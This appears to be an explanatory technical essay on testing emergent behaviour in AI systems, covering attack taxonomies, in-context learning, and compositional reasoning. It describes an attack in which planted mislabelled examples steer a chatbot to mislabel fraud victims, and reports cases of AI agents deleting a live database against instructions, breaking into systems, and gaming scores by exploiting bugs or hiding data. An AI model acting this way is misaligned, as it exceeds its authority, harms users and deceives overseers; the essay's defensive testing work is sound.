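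The second scenario concerns welfare benefits. One agency's AI agent marks a claimant as high risk, perhaps because of her postcode. Other agencies receive the label without the data behind it. Their agents have learned from similar data, so they tend to agree, and each treats the others' agreement as confirmation. Investigators look harder at people with the label, so they find more irregularities among them. Some of these people stop claiming, which the agencies' models count as a fall in need. Eventually many citizens lose trust in the system and withdraw from it.

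Darius and colleagues constructed these scenarios from published research. They did not observe or simulate either chain of events, and as far as they know, no welfare authority uses groups of interacting agents yet. Some individual steps have better support. They cite a study of herding among energy-market participants during crises, and a simulation of AI pricing at car-charging stations that found moderate tacit collusion. Much of the welfare scenario comes from SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud. The authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods, and its risk labels could pass to other agencies.

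Evidence for the individual steps does not show that the whole chain is likely. If a chain has six steps, and each has an even chance of happening once any earlier steps have happened, the last step happens less than 2% of the time. The scenarios are more useful as a source of tests than as forecasts. For example, a tester could plant a false "high risk" label in a trial system, see how far it spreads, then correct the original and check whether the copies disappear.

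### A list of four behaviours

A simpler approach is to list the behaviours themselves. One such list has four entries, each with its own research literature:

- **In-context learning** is picking up a task or rule from the prompt alone, with no change to the model's weights (its parameters). Given three complaints that someone has marked "urgent" or "routine", the bank's chatbot may sort a fourth correctly.
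- **Compositional reasoning** is solving a new task by combining skills or facts that the model learned separately. A chatbot that can convert currencies and calculate interest may be able to work out the interest on a foreign loan.
- **Self-organisation** is order that arises among interacting parts or agents without a central plan. Several chatbots that share a queue might begin to divide up the customers, though nobody told them to.
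- **Adversarial brittleness** is failure on inputs that an opponent chooses, despite good performance on ordinary ones.

These four categories can overlap because they are different sorts of thing. In-context learning is a process, compositional reasoning is an ability, self-organisation is something a group does, and adversarial brittleness is a weakness. Similarly, if the bank sorted its staff into trainees, people who are good at arithmetic, members of a team and people who are easily deceived, one employee could be all four.

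The same is true of AI systems. Suppose the chatbots in the queue learn from one another's messages which customers to take, and combine this with what they already know about loans to work out a fair division. A dishonest customer then discovers an odd request that sends every case to the same chatbot. All four entries apply, so if the bank counted its failures by entry, the total would be larger than the number of failures.

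This matters less when the bank is choosing tests, because each entry suggests a different test. For in-context learning, testers can vary the examples in the prompt. For compositional reasoning, they can try combinations of skills that did not appear together in training. They have to run agents together to find self-organisation. They have to search for the worst input, instead of sampling typical ones, to find brittleness.

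The list's four entries also leave out programs that get a good score without doing what their developers wanted. *“Magical” Emergent Behaviours in AI*, by the security consultant Marin Ivezic, gives several examples of emergent behaviour without dividing them into kinds. Chatbots at Facebook that developed their own shorthand while negotiating would count as self-organisation, but two other examples are of the missing kind. A program that was supposed to turn satellite photographs into street maps and back again hid details of the photograph in the map so that it could restore them later. An agent playing the video game *Q\*bert* triggered a bug that gave it nearly a million points without completing further levels.

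For every case, Ivezic recommends monitoring the system, detecting the behaviour, analysing it, assessing the risk and adding controls. This procedure is sensible, but it does not help a tester decide where to look. To catch the map program, a tester might alter the map slightly and check whether the restored photograph loses far more detail than it should. For the video game, comparing the score with the number of levels completed would be enough.

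The list also omits harmful tendencies. A tendency is what a system is inclined to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do. A chatbot may be able to give honest advice and still mislead customers. Testers need a fifth entry for such cases, because a test that shows only what the chatbot can do would not reveal the problem.

### Sorting attacks

Security specialists start with the attacker. In a guide for NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by five features:

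- the type of AI system, either predictive (such as an image classifier) or generative (such as a chatbot)
- the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place
- the attacker's goal
- the attacker's capabilities and access
- what the attacker knows about the system.

The main headings mostly follow the attacker's goal, which may be to stop a system from working, make it give wrong results or extract private information. Generative systems have a further heading for misuse. Supply-chain attacks also have their own heading, although a supply chain is a way into a system rather than a goal.

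The same technique can therefore appear under several goals. Prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to make a model depart from its instructions, is listed under stopping the system, causing wrong results, breaching privacy and misuse. This overlap does little harm if testers record the goal and the technique separately, but it can distort a count of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues give prompt injection the same reference number wherever it appears, but they give model poisoning, which is tampering with the model itself, three different numbers. Counting by reference number would therefore treat prompt injection as one kind of attack and model poisoning as three.

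The bigger limitation for emergent behaviour is that Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures when nobody is attacking, such as inaccuracy. If the bank's chatbots begin to collude by themselves, the scheme doesn't cover this behaviour until somebody exploits it.

The network company Cisco has tried to cover more. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) list 19 objectives an attacker might have, 40 techniques for achieving them, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content. They compare their framework with those of NIST and others on seven points, and only theirs gets a plain "yes" on all seven. This is weak evidence, because they chose the points and awarded the marks themselves. They also admit that one technique can serve several objectives, so their categories overlap as NIST's do.

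Nine months later, Cisco merged the first version's separate objectives for prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) into one objective, Goal Hijacking, in the 2026 version. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the distinction was difficult to apply in practice. Five researchers classifying the hardest attacks would probably give different answers. Automatic detectors also performed worse because they had to separate categories that overlapped heavily.

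Cisco gives no figures for how often its researchers disagreed. A common measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort the same 100 attacks, and each labels 40 as prompt injection, 40 as jailbreaking and 20 as data poisoning. They agree on all the poisoning cases but on only 50 of the other 80, so their observed agreement is 70%. Chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 36%, which makes kappa about 0.53. If they merge prompt injection and jailbreaking, they agree on every attack and kappa rises to 1.

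However, merging categories can improve agreement simply by leaving testers fewer categories to disagree about, so the merger is an improvement only if they lose no distinction they need. Cisco tries to preserve these distinctions by recording the source of the input and the appropriate defences at a lower level. That is probably wise, since it is often easier to establish where a piece of text came from than to decide whether an attack is a jailbreak. But without figures, nobody can tell whether some of the old disagreement has just moved to the lower level.

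Cisco has also written a detailed specification for each category, with examples that fall just inside and just outside it. It argues that people cannot keep so much detail in mind, while an AI model can apply the whole text to every case. This should make one company's labels more consistent, but it does not make them correct, and another model might apply the same text differently.

The 2026 version also adds Agentic Autonomy Failures, an objective that needs no attacker. It covers excessive agency (exceeding the authority the agent was given), goal drift (changing course without an outside instruction) and reward hacking (pursuing the appearance of success). Cisco's example of excessive agency is a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. When OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems a year later, Cisco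 classed the incident as both reward hacking and excessive agency.

Objectives were originally the goals of an attacker, so this addition changes what the framework classifies. It also makes some labels depend on how thorough an investigation is. Suppose an agent reads 500 documents and then starts doing something else. Cisco would label this goal drift if investigators find no instruction that could explain the change, but the label would become goal hijacking if they later found one hidden in document 312. Cisco rightly defends the distinction on the grounds that the controls differ, since filtering documents will not help an agent that drifts by itself. But testers should treat "goal drift" as provisional until they have checked what the agent read.

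### Four hard cases

The table applies the published definitions to four cases that do not fit neatly. Some of the placements are open to argument.

| Case | Fromm's types | List of four | NIST | Cisco, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot learns a rule from its prompt | I | In-context learning | None, unless an attacker wrote the prompt | None, unless the rule diverts it from its instructions; then Goal Hijacking |
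| Agents coordinate although nobody asked them to | IIa, IIb or III, depending on the loops | Self-organisation | None, unless an attacker steers them | Agentic Autonomy Failures, if they exceed their authority |
| A strong game program loses to an odd strategy | Ib, as an unintended fault | Adversarial brittleness | Evasion: inputs that an attacker chooses to cause an error | Manipulation of inputs, but not Goal Hijacking, since the program still plays to win |
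| A model misbehaves broadly after training on a narrow task | Ib, as an unintended fault | None | Data poisoning, if an attacker supplied the training data | Agentic Autonomy Failures if it acts as an agent; harmful content if it only writes |

Fromm's types separate the coordinating agents from the other three cases but group those three as type I, although they need very different tests. Even that separation depends on whether one includes training. During training, the error of the whole model determines how each weight changes. This is feedback from the whole to its parts, so anyone who includes training could call every neural network type IIa.

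The list of four clearly classifies three of the cases but not the last. The attack schemes can often classify a case only once someone knows who was responsible. For example, NIST's scheme covers a model's misbehaviour after narrow training if an attacker planted the data, but not if the developer chose the data in good faith. The models in these two cases might behave identically, and a tester would examine them the same way.

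The controls would differ, however. If an attacker planted the data, the developer needs to check its suppliers, while a developer who caused the problem by accident needs to test more broadly after every round of training. It therefore makes sense to record the behaviour and its cause separately. Testers can describe the behaviour as soon as they see it, choose their next tests accordingly, and fill in the cause when they find it.

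## In-context learning

In-context learning means picking up a task or rule from the prompt alone. It works even if the prompt doesn't state the rule. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) showed a LLaMA 3 model two examples, 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, and then asked for 8 + 3. The model answered 12, which fits the unstated rule of adding the two numbers and then adding one.

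### What counts as in-context learning

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. The usual way is to give a model a few examples of a task and score it on new cases. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use a broader measure. A model's loss tends to fall as it reads further into a text, because it has more to go on, so they calculate

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

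and average it over many texts. A model whose loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th scores −0.4, and a lower score means more learning. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's choice of task, but it also counts such things as noticing that a letter is in French. To find out whether a customer can teach the bank's chatbot a new rule, a tester needs the narrower measure.

Three other ways of changing a model's answers are easy to confuse with in-context learning.

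| | What changes | Where the rule comes from | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Only the prompt | Examples, from which the model infers it | When the examples leave the prompt |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Extra training data | When somebody retrains or replaces the model |
| Retrieval | Only the prompt, to which software adds documents | Often there is none; the documents supply facts | When the documents leave the prompt |
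| Following an instruction | Only the prompt | A sentence that states it | When the instruction leaves the prompt |

Retrieval and in-context learning can overlap, for instance when the bank's search tool fetches a page of worked examples and the model learns from them. Testers can isolate in-context learning by inventing a rule that no document contains and no instruction mentions, such as adding an extra one to every sum.

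### Copying an earlier pattern

The best-understood mechanism is the induction head. An attention head is one of many units in a model that each pick out earlier tokens to use. Suppose a letter mentions "Ms Okafor" near the top, and the model has just written "Ms" again. If each word is one token, two heads in different layers produce the next word together:

1. The first head copies information about each token's predecessor into that token, so "Okafor" now carries a record that "Ms" came before it.
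2. The second, the induction head, looks for a token that followed an earlier "Ms" and finds "Okafor".
3. It makes "Okafor" more likely as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones. Olsson and colleagues think large models also use a looser version, which matches similar items instead of identical ones. A new complaint would then tend to get the same label as an earlier complaint that resembles it.

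Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as most of the in-context learning appeared. When the researchers altered the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of in-context learning changed to match. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the researchers called their case preliminary.

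Later work has strengthened the causal evidence. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled every induction head in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance, so something other than induction heads must have contributed to its predictions. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

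However, copying is probably only part of the explanation. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads are distinct from, but correlated with, the heads that produce function vectors, which are internal summaries of the task that the examples demonstrate. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) of models that had to recognise abstract patterns, such as ABA rather than ABB, regardless of the tokens used. The heads that continued these patterns overlapped heavily with the function-vector heads (a correlation of 0.86) and hardly at all with ordinary induction heads (0.11).

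In-context learning also depends on the training data. Bonial and colleagues cite a finding that models complete random patterns less reliably when the tokens are rare in their training text, which a pure copying rule would not predict. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that induction heads take longer to form when the training contexts are longer.

In-context learning can disappear after it emerges. In a two-layer model that Berti and colleagues describe, a hybrid strategy that relied partly on the weights replaced it. The second-layer heads worked as before, but the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token, which removed step 1.

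### Working out which task the prompt sets

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that in-context learning comes from the structure of the training text. A biography keeps to one person and often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what sort of document it is reading. A prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, then gives Marie Curie's name, lets the model make the same kind of inference, and GPT-3 continues with "Polish".

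Formally, the model averages over the possible tasks, or "concepts":

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | task, prompt) × *p*(task | prompt)

Each example changes how probable the tasks are. With *n* examples, the weight of a wrong task relative to the right one is about exp(*n* × *r*), where *r* is negative if the examples distinguish the two tasks well enough. If each example is half as likely under the wrong task, the wrong task's relative weight after ten examples is 1/1,024. A few examples can therefore be enough to identify the task, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

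The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's task is among those in the training text. Xie and colleagues supported it with small models trained on artificial documents. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the models needed documents with a consistent underlying concept to learn from context. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

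*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models. But the assumption that the task must be familiar looks too strict. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, behave like Bayesian predictors even on classes of functions they were not trained on. Bonial and colleagues report that models given one definition of an invented phrase, "winking at pringles", could interpret new uses of it.

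### Learning during a single pass

The third account uses the word "learning" most literally. Developers usually train a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attention layer can change a prediction in the same way gradient descent would, while the layer's weights stay fixed.

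Suppose the prompt contains *N* pairs of numbers (*x*, *y*), and the task is to predict *y* from a new *x*. A simple model predicts *y* = *Wx*, starting with *W* = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size *η*, gives

new prediction = (*η*/*N*) × Σ *y*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ × *x*_new

A simplified attention layer can predict the answer for a new input by adding up the example answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Here the weight is the product of the two inputs. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a new input of 3, the weights are 3 and 6, so the sum is (3 × 2) + (6 × 4) = 30. Multiplying by a step size of 0.2 gives 6, which is correct for the rule "double it".

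Von Oswald and colleagues then trained single attention layers on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and their weights matched the hand-built version once the researchers allowed for equivalent ways of writing them. This is strong evidence, but only for layers without the softmax, a non-linear step in ordinary attention. The researchers expected their account to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

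*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tests what it calls the task-learning view, which includes both the Bayesian and the gradient-descent accounts. On this view, a model should adopt any rule that its examples consistently demonstrate. The researchers swapped the meanings of the labels, and models of 1 to 12 billion parameters never learned the swapped rule, with a reported success rate of exactly zero across thousands of predictions. A model that guessed between two labels would match the swapped rule about half the time, so the reported rate may be a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy. The result is harder to reconcile with a general learning algorithm than with Bayesian inference, where a strong enough initial belief can survive a few contrary examples.

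### How much of emergence is in-context learning?

Wei and colleagues found most of their sudden jumps using prompts that contained worked examples. Sheng Lu and colleagues (2023) tested which abilities remained without the examples. Berti and colleagues report that Sheng Lu's team tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks and separated the effects of examples, training on instructions and chain-of-thought prompting. Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on 20 of the 22 tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which depends on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which depends on language skill. Sheng Lu's team concluded that most emergent abilities are in-context learning combined with memory and language skill.

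Models trained on instructions complicate this claim because they can solve many tasks without examples. Bonial and colleagues report that Sheng Lu's team ran 1,000 experiments and found a large overlap between the tasks these models solve without examples and the tasks other models solve with them. The team took this overlap as evidence of a common mechanism, but the evidence is fairly weak because two systems can solve the same tasks by different methods.

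Berti and colleagues object that the tested models are old, and point out that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. But a high score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. A more basic problem is that in-context learning improves with scale. Sheng Lu's team suggests that it eventually becomes powerful enough for a given task, so a developer would still have to predict when that will happen.

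An experiment by Elhady and colleagues gives the claim some indirect support. They continued training Llama 2, a model trained mainly on English, in Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. When they used only the new language, the model lost almost all its in-context learning within 2,000 training steps. When 20% of the text was English, it kept more than 94%. The two versions had nearly the same loss in the new language, but in the Basque experiment only the version trained with some English improved suddenly on multiple-choice questions. Some abilities therefore seem to depend on in-context learning, which can disappear even when the model's loss looks normal.

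Bonial and colleagues argue that models can use in-context learning only for tasks that closely resemble the examples. This would limit what a model can work out by itself, but it wouldn't protect the bank from an outsider who supplies the right examples.

### Who writes the context

The context is everything the model reads before it answers. With a bank's chatbot, for example, the bank writes the standing instructions, the customer writes the messages, and strangers write many of the emails and web pages the chatbot fetches. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens.

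Suppose the chatbot sorts complaints, and a fraudster sends a letter that quotes 50 earlier reports of missing money, each labelled "routine". If the chatbot picks up the pattern, it may also label a report about the fraudster's victim as routine. The letter contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it. Examples in a prompt can also induce broader misconduct, which is classified under harmful tendencies.

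The effect can grow with the number of examples. In the Bayesian account, each example multiplies the odds in favour of the new rule. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, that additional examples helped large models more than small ones when the labels were meaningless words. Olsson and colleagues warn that in-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after a long context.

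### A relabelling test

A harmless way to measure this influence is to swap the labels on examples of positive and negative sentiment. Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models 16 mislabelled examples of each class, then scored their answers against the true labels. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would score close to zero. One of OpenAI's InstructGPT models fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while small models' scores mostly stayed the same. The GPT-3 models dropped to about 50%, which means that the examples stopped them from applying the labels they had learned in training but didn't get them to apply the swapped ones.

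These figures come from a single number of examples. To find the point at which the prompt overrides the trained rule, a tester can vary the number, *k*:

1. Choose a few hundred customer messages that the model labels correctly when it sees no examples.
2. Put *k* other messages in the prompt with their labels swapped, half of them positive and half negative. Use 0, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, up to the longest context the product allows.
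3. For each *k*, record how many answers follow the prompt, how many follow the trained rule and how many do neither.
4. Repeat with different examples in a different order, since both can affect the result.
5. Run the same test with correct labels, and again with neutral ones such as "foo" and "bar".

The neutral labels show whether a model that ignores swapped labels is relying on its training or can't learn from examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained on instructions, learned neutral labels better than PaLM did but never followed swapped labels more often than chance.

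The Bayesian account predicts the shape of the curve. Suppose the model initially favours the trained rule by odds of *O* to 1, and each swapped example multiplies the odds in favour of the new rule by *m*. Then

share of answers that follow the prompt = *m*^*k* / (*O* + *m*^*k*)

and the prompt takes over at *k* = ln *O* / ln *m*. The table shows two imaginary models, both with *O* = 10,000.

| Swapped examples | Model A (*m* = 3) | Model B (*m* = 1.5) |
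|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 40% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 98% | 1.3% |
| 16 | Almost 100% | 6% |
| 32 | Almost 100% | 98% |

Model A abandons its rule at about nine examples and model B at about 23. A tester who stopped at 16 would conclude that model B was fairly safe, although another 16 examples would make it abandon its rule almost completely.

Real curves will be less tidy, because examples are not independent and some answers will follow neither rule. A tester can still plot ln(share / (1 − share)) against *k*. If the account holds, the points form a straight line, whose slope measures how much each example counts and whose value at *k* = 0 measures the strength of the trained rule. If the line flattens out, that suggests something else is limiting the effect. With only 100 messages, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so finding the crossing point requires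 more messages.

The tester should also note where accuracy first drops below what the bank can accept, because a chatbot at the crossing point gets half its labels wrong and has already failed. The number of examples needed to reach the crossing point applies only to this rule. A model that needs 23 examples to reverse its use of "positive" might need many more, or fewer, to ignore a rule about customers' money.

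### Controls on context

Four controls follow from this: marking where each piece of text came from, ranking the sources of instructions, limiting how much untrusted text the model reads, and retesting at full context length. The experiments above provide only indirect evidence for marking and ranking.

Marking means telling the model where a passage comes from, such as a customer's letter. An induction head matches patterns regardless of who wrote them, so a mark is unlikely to help unless training has taught the model to treat marked text differently. Ranking, in which the bank's instructions outrank the customer's and both outrank a fetched document, also depends on training. Flan-PaLM's resistance to swapped labels suggests that training can help a model keep to a rule despite contrary examples. But InstructGPT models are also trained to follow instructions, and one of them followed the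 swapped labels most of the time, so such training isn't a dependable defence.

Later training can also weaken this resistance. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), researchers trained models on tasks whose labels were arbitrary symbols. The models became much better at following swapped labels, although the training had included none. A developer who used such training to improve in-context learning could unintentionally weaken a safeguard.

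The evidence most directly supports a limit on untrusted text, because the relabelling curve shows the effect of a given number of examples. If accuracy becomes unacceptable at 12 examples, the bank could keep the number in untrusted text well below that. It would have to count examples across all the documents in a conversation, since an attacker could spread them among several. With this limit, the chatbot could no longer read some long contracts or complaint histories all at once.

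Filtering out anything that looks like a labelled example is less promising. Jerry Wei and colleagues tried several layouts, including arrows, brackets and questions with answers, on OpenAI's largest Codex model. Its average accuracy with neutral labels stayed between 77.9% and 87.7%. A filter that recognised only one layout would miss others that work about as well.

Bonial and colleagues recommend keeping prompt templates fixed where possible, regularly checking a few questions whose answers contradict the model's training, and having a person approve decisions with serious consequences. They do not measure how much any of this helps. The bank can measure the first three controls itself by running the relabelling test with and without each one. If marking moves the crossing point from 9 examples to 20, it helps against a short letter but not against a long one. Having a person approve each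 large transfer is a separate safeguard, provided they check the original request and not just the chatbot's summary.

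## Compositional reasoning

Compositional reasoning, in which a model combines separately learned skills or facts to solve a new task, can produce behaviour that tests of single skills miss. Models often fail at long tasks even when they can do each step.

### Combining or remembering

Suppose a tester asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could recall the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But its training data may also include many texts that mention the actress and the United States together, and a guess based on those would give the same answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore drop any question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

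A stricter method is to use invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including GPT-4o on made-up facts, then asked them questions that required joining two facts without writing out the steps. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one of them was real. Testing with only invented facts would therefore have underestimated the models' ability.

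Correct answers can also come from faulty working. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents a multiplication as a graph of small operations, such as multiplying two digits or carrying a number. When models multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit ones, 82.3% of the correct answers contained at least one wrong step. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised some of the products. A model can also learn shortcuts for part of an answer without learning to multiply. For example, the last digit of 47 × 83 must be 1 because 7 × 3 is 21.

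Testers can check whether a system fails because it has trouble combining skills or because it is weak at one of them by first scoring each skill separately. If a bank's chatbot converts currencies correctly 95% of the time and calculates interest correctly 90% of the time, it should correctly answer about 86% of foreign loan questions that require both, assuming independent errors. A score of 60% would suggest that it has trouble combining the two skills.

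### How skills combine as models grow

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from the number of ways skills can be combined. Ten thousand skills can form about 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of four, probably far more than any training text demonstrates. If a model can handle even a tenth of these groups, it must have learned to handle some it never saw in training.

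Their theory divides text into short pieces, each of which requires a random set of skills. To understand a sentence in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", for example, a reader must work out who "they" are and know something about demonstrations. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood each piece. The main argument then runs roughly as follows:

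1. Suppose the model makes a mistake on 10% of the pieces.
2. Join the pieces at random in pairs. At most 20% of the pairs contain a mistake, and each pair requires twice as many skills as a single piece.
3. Make the model and its training data ten times larger. Under typical scaling laws, this roughly halves the part of the loss that better prediction can remove. Mistakes fall to about 5% of single pieces and at most 10% of pairs.
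4. The error rate for pairs of pieces is now no higher than it was for single pieces, so the performance that the theory guaranteed for single skills now applies to pairs of skills.

Another tenfold increase does the same for groups of four. Since training computation is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, each increase takes about a hundred times the computation. That is between four and five of the threefold steps Barrett and colleagues recommended. However, Arora and Goyal prove only a minimum, and real models may improve faster, so a developer can't rely on this to predict when these abilities will appear.

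The proof also assumes that scaling laws hold and that skills mix at random. Its guarantee covers most groups of skills, so it doesn't show whether a model can handle the particular combination a tester is worried about. Theorists also disagree about how suddenly such abilities appear. Arora and Goyal regard emergence as mostly gradual, while *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) defines a combined task as learned when paths link all the skills it needs, and predicts a sharp transition.

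### When every part must be in place

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained small image generators to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small, leaving some combinations out of training. The small blue triangle was the hardest of these because it differed from every training example in at least two properties. The model had learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but the ability to draw small blue triangles emerged quite suddenly around the fortieth.

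The researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. Averaging the three instead gave a smooth curve. As with the multi-token answers discussed earlier, multiplying success rates makes improvement look abrupt, but here the task requires it because all three attributes must be right. If a customer asks for a small blue triangle, a small red one is wrong even though its shape and size are correct.

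Multiplication probably does not fully explain the jump. Colour lagged well behind shape and size, so the combination could not succeed until colour improved. A tester who recorded all three scores would have seen that colour was the missing component.

Okawa and colleagues also give a simple model of the delay. Suppose a network has probability *p* of learning each component in any one training step, learns them independently and never forgets them. Then

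chance that all *n* components are in place after *t* steps = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.05, a task with one component reaches an even chance after 14 steps, a task with ten after 53, and a task with a hundred after 97. The number of steps therefore grows much more slowly than the number of components, and once nearly all the components are in place, many combined abilities can appear close together.

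Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. When they repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, the pattern held only partly, and the model learned one new combination before it learned the training examples.

A model can also know the parts of a task and still fail to combine them. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained small language models to apply a series of five substitutions to a string of six symbols. Each step had five options, including leaving the string unchanged, so there were 3,125 possible series. Models trained on between 30 and 100 of these series could do nearly all of them. Models trained only on single substitutions learned each one but couldn't combine them.

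Writing out the intermediate strings helped a great deal. Without them, a model trained on 2,000 of the 3,125 series still failed on new ones, probably because it had to do everything in one pass through its layers. If a model applies substitution A in an early layer and B in a later one, it can do A then B, but to do B then A it needs another copy of A in a layer after B. A model that writes down each result can start again from the first layer. However, models could learn to combine a substitution with a change of order in a single pass, perhaps because the substitution affects the symbols and the reordering affects their positions.

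Ramesh and colleagues also found that models don't always learn simple abilities first. A model trained mostly on single substitutions learned short combinations before long ones, but one trained on 25 random series did better on the longer ones. Testers therefore can't assume that a model that fails at pairs will fail at everything more complicated.

Later training can extend a model's ability to combine skills, but researchers disagree about whether it can create that ability. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier training had included some two-part problems. Without that earlier training, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. This conflicts with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning taught models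 to combine skills they already had. *Composition-RL* (2026) likewise reports that training on two-part problems improved performance on three-part ones. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), the benefit of training was modest when the new tasks also needed skills that the training hadn't covered.

### Where long chains fail

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when they trained it on worked solutions. Many of its wrong values came from correct operations on numbers that were already wrong.

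To explain this, Dziri and colleagues suppose that a model makes a new mistake with probability *ε* at each step and gets back to the right value after a mistake with probability at most *c*. On a very long chain, the chance of a correct final answer then falls to no more than

*c* / (*c* + *ε*)

If *ε* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, that limit is about 9%. They think *c* is usually tiny, because a model that starts from a wrong number will reach the right one only by luck. But a model that checks its work could recover much more often. If *c* were 5%, the limit would rise to 83%, so the formula doesn't imply that every model will fail at long tasks.

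Reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, have completed much longer sequences of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for a sequence of those words. The researchers supplied both the facts and the plan, so the models only had to carry out the plan. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and models that answered without any working managed no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected one, its success rate per step would have to be about 99.99%.

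The same experiments show why raising the success rate per step to the power of the number of steps only approximates the success rate for the whole task. In models that answered without reasoning, errors became more frequent as the task went on. When Akshit Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier conversation to contain more mistakes, the models made more mistakes afterwards. This resembles in-context learning, with the model continuing its own pattern of errors. The reasoning models they tested didn't have this problem.

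Accuracy still falls on more difficult chains. *CodeWalk* (2026) tests whether models can tell how a program's running time grows with its input, using programs that join up to ten stages of code.

| Model | One stage | Two stages | Ten stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | | 35.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.8% | | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 3.8% | Near zero |

If each stage were an independent problem, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ten stages would be 0.688¹⁰, or about 2%. It did far better, perhaps because the programs it gets wrong at one stage have difficulties that don't recur at every stage. The small model mostly ran out of its allowance for working before answering, so a tester would need to know whether an attacker could raise that allowance.

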